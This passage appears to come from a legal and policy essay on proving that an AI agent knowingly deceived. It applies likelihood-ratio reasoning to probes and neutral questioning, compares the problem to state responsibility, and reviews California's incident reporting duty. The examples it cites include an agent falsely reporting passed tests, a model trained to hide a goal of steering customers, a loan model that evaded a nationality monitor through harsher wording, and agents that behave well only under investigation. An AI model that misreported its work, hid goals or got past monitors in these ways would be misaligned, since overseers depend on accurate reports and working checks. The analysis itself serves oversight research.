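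Other developers have accidentally exposed their models' written reasoning to training. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* notes that one of Anthropic's errors affected about 8 per cent of the reasoning texts, and that the company did not notice for a long time. The effect may depend on how strong the training pressure is. OpenAI's *Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL* (2026) reports no clear loss in how well the reasoning reveals misbehaviour after the company's own accidents, but does not rule out effects that are harder to measure.

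### Adding up two pieces of evidence

Each of these methods is fallible, so an investigator would want to combine them. For example, the agent might name the failed tests when asked neutrally, and a probe might also flag its original report as a knowing falsehood.

Of 1,000 false reports like this one, agents made 100 knowingly and 900 by mistake, so the odds that the agent knew start at 1 to 9. In reruns, agents answer the neutral question correctly for 90 per cent of the knowing reports and 15 per cent of the mistaken ones. A correct answer is therefore six times as common when the agent knew, which is a likelihood ratio of 6. The probe flags 80 per cent of the knowing reports and 8 per cent of the mistaken ones, a ratio of 10.

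If the two tests go wrong independently, the investigator can multiply the starting odds by both ratios:

1/9 × 6 × 10 = 60/9

The odds are now about 6.7 to 1 that the agent knew, or a probability of 87 per cent.

But the tests may go wrong for the same reason. If the failures were in the log and the agent overlooked them, a direct question will bring them out, and the probe may also react to the contradiction between the log and the report. Suppose that, among mistaken reports where the neutral question brings out the truth, the probe flags 40 per cent. Once the investigator has the answer to the question, the probe's ratio is only 80 divided by 40, or 2:

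1/9 × 6 × 2 = 12/9

The probability that the agent knew falls to 57 per cent.

| Evidence | Knowing reports left | Mistaken reports left | Probability that the agent knew |
|---|---|---|---|
| The false report alone | 100 | 900 | 10% |
| The neutral question brings out the truth | 90 | 135 | 40% |
| The probe also flags the report, and the tests are independent | 72 | about 11 | 87% |
| The probe also flags the report, and the tests share a weakness | 72 | 54 | 57% |

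The probe's overall false alarm rate is 8 per cent in both of the last two rows, but in the last row most of its false alarms are on the same reports as the neutral question's. Someone who checked each test separately would not notice the difference. To find the shared weakness, a developer has to run both tests on the same set of known mistakes.

Existing methods may well share weaknesses. Hollinsworth and colleagues built part of their training data from MASK, so a probe trained on that data could inherit errors from MASK's labels. The pieces of evidence from 1949 were probably more independent of each other, since a mistake about what a sentry could see from a hill would not explain why diplomats said nothing about the mines.

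The starting odds matter just as much. If only 10 of the 1,000 false reports were made knowingly, even two independent tests would leave the probability at 38 per cent. A probability of 87 per cent would be a strong reason to stop using the agent, but it would not satisfy a court that requires proof beyond reasonable doubt.

### Where the comparison with a state breaks down

When lawyers say that a state knew something, they usually mean that some official knew it. The agent's knowledge can't be traced to a person in the same way, because the developer's staff may have known nothing about the failed tests. Saying that the agent knew means that it meets a definition of knowing, such as giving consistent answers when it has no reason to lie. Such a definition can help predict what a model will do without settling whether it has a mind.

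The dispute over which officials count nevertheless has a parallel here. Hollinsworth and colleagues trained a model to steer business customers towards a fictional company that rents out computer chips, and to deny doing so. Their probe caught 94 per cent of these denials. When the system prompt marked the user as a non-paying customer, the model behaved normally, and the probe flagged the same denial only 2 per cent of the time. Hollinsworth and colleagues suggest that the persona the model adopts for these users "believes" that it has no hidden goal.

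This resembles the state whose intelligence service knew about the torture while its interior ministry did not. Researchers are divided much as the lawyers are. Cooney and colleagues call a denial a lie only if the model knows the truth in the context where it makes the denial, whereas some earlier studies required only that the model held the belief in some context. The narrower definition of lying is fairer, but it should not reassure a safety inspector, because a model that knows nothing of its goal during the inspection may still pursue it with other customers.

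Error is also a much more plausible innocent explanation for a model than it was for Albania. Ships laid mines for two hours in a strait that Albania was guarding, so its claim to have noticed nothing needed explaining. Models often make mistakes such as misreading a long log, so an investigator should start from lower odds that the model knew the truth and require more evidence to conclude that it did.

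Albania held the evidence about itself, so the Court could count Albania's failure to investigate against it. A model does not normally control its own records. A missing log of the failed tests may be a reason to suspect the developer, but it is hardly evidence of what the agent knew, unless the agent deleted the log.

California leaves most of the investigation to the developer, which must report an incident within 15 days of discovering it. Members of the public can also report incidents, but they will rarely see what happens inside a company. The developer's reports are exempt from the state's public records law, and a large developer that fails to report faces a penalty of at most $1 million per violation. Because the deadline runs from discovery, a developer that never checks a suspicious report by rerunning the model may never have anything to disclose. The Act does not require the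 developer to keep the model's weights, and without them nobody can repeat the test. Redwood Research reviewed a draft of OpenAI's account of its training accidents and argued in *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* that outsiders should check whether companies have adequate evidence for their claims about risk.

If the weights and inputs survive, a developer can rerun the agent thousands of times, changing one detail at a time, whereas the Court's experts at Saranda tested one ship on one evening. Repetition reduces the uncertainty due to chance, but it does not correct a badly designed test. If the agent recognises the reruns as an investigation and behaves well in all of them, adding more runs will not make the results less misleading.

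### Defining deception by conduct alone

Given these difficulties, a legislature might prefer to ignore what the model knew. The main argument for doing so, set out by Cooney and colleagues, is that the aim is to prevent harmful behaviour whatever the model believes. They add that even an honest model might pursue a bad goal without being aware of it enough to report it.

Smith and colleagues discuss a model that researchers trained to summarise loan applications. The researchers rewarded it for favouring certain nationalities and used a monitor to penalise any mention of nationality. The model learned to describe the disfavoured applicants more critically, which got past the monitor. It may have planned this, or it may only have picked up a habit of harsher wording. A rule that required knowledge might not cover the model, even though it got past the monitor either way.

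Evidence of what a model knew helps to predict what it will do next. Cooney and colleagues point out that a single dangerous act can be hard to distinguish from a mistake that is unlikely to happen again, whereas evidence that the model also had a harmful goal suggests that it will try again. The right remedy also depends on what the model knew. An agent that overlooks failed tests may only need a shorter log, but that would not stop an agent from deliberately concealing them. A rule based on conduct alone could also overwhelm a regulator with ordinary errors, though California limits this by requiring a materially increased risk of catastrophe.

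A rule could instead define deception as making a false statement much more often when the truth would block the model's task, or when its inputs suggest that nobody can check. The agent that falsely reported success in 940 runs with the release rule and 30 without it would meet this definition, and nobody would have to decide whether it had beliefs. But the loan model might not meet it, because a habit of harsher wording could persist after the monitor was removed.

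For a duty to report, it therefore seems better to keep California's wording and read it as requiring no proof of knowledge or intent. A mistaken report does little harm, and for the same reason the International Court of Justice set a low threshold for investigating allegations of terrorist financing. Evidence of what the model knew matters more after the report, when the developer decides whether correcting the agent's error is enough or whether to stop using the agent.
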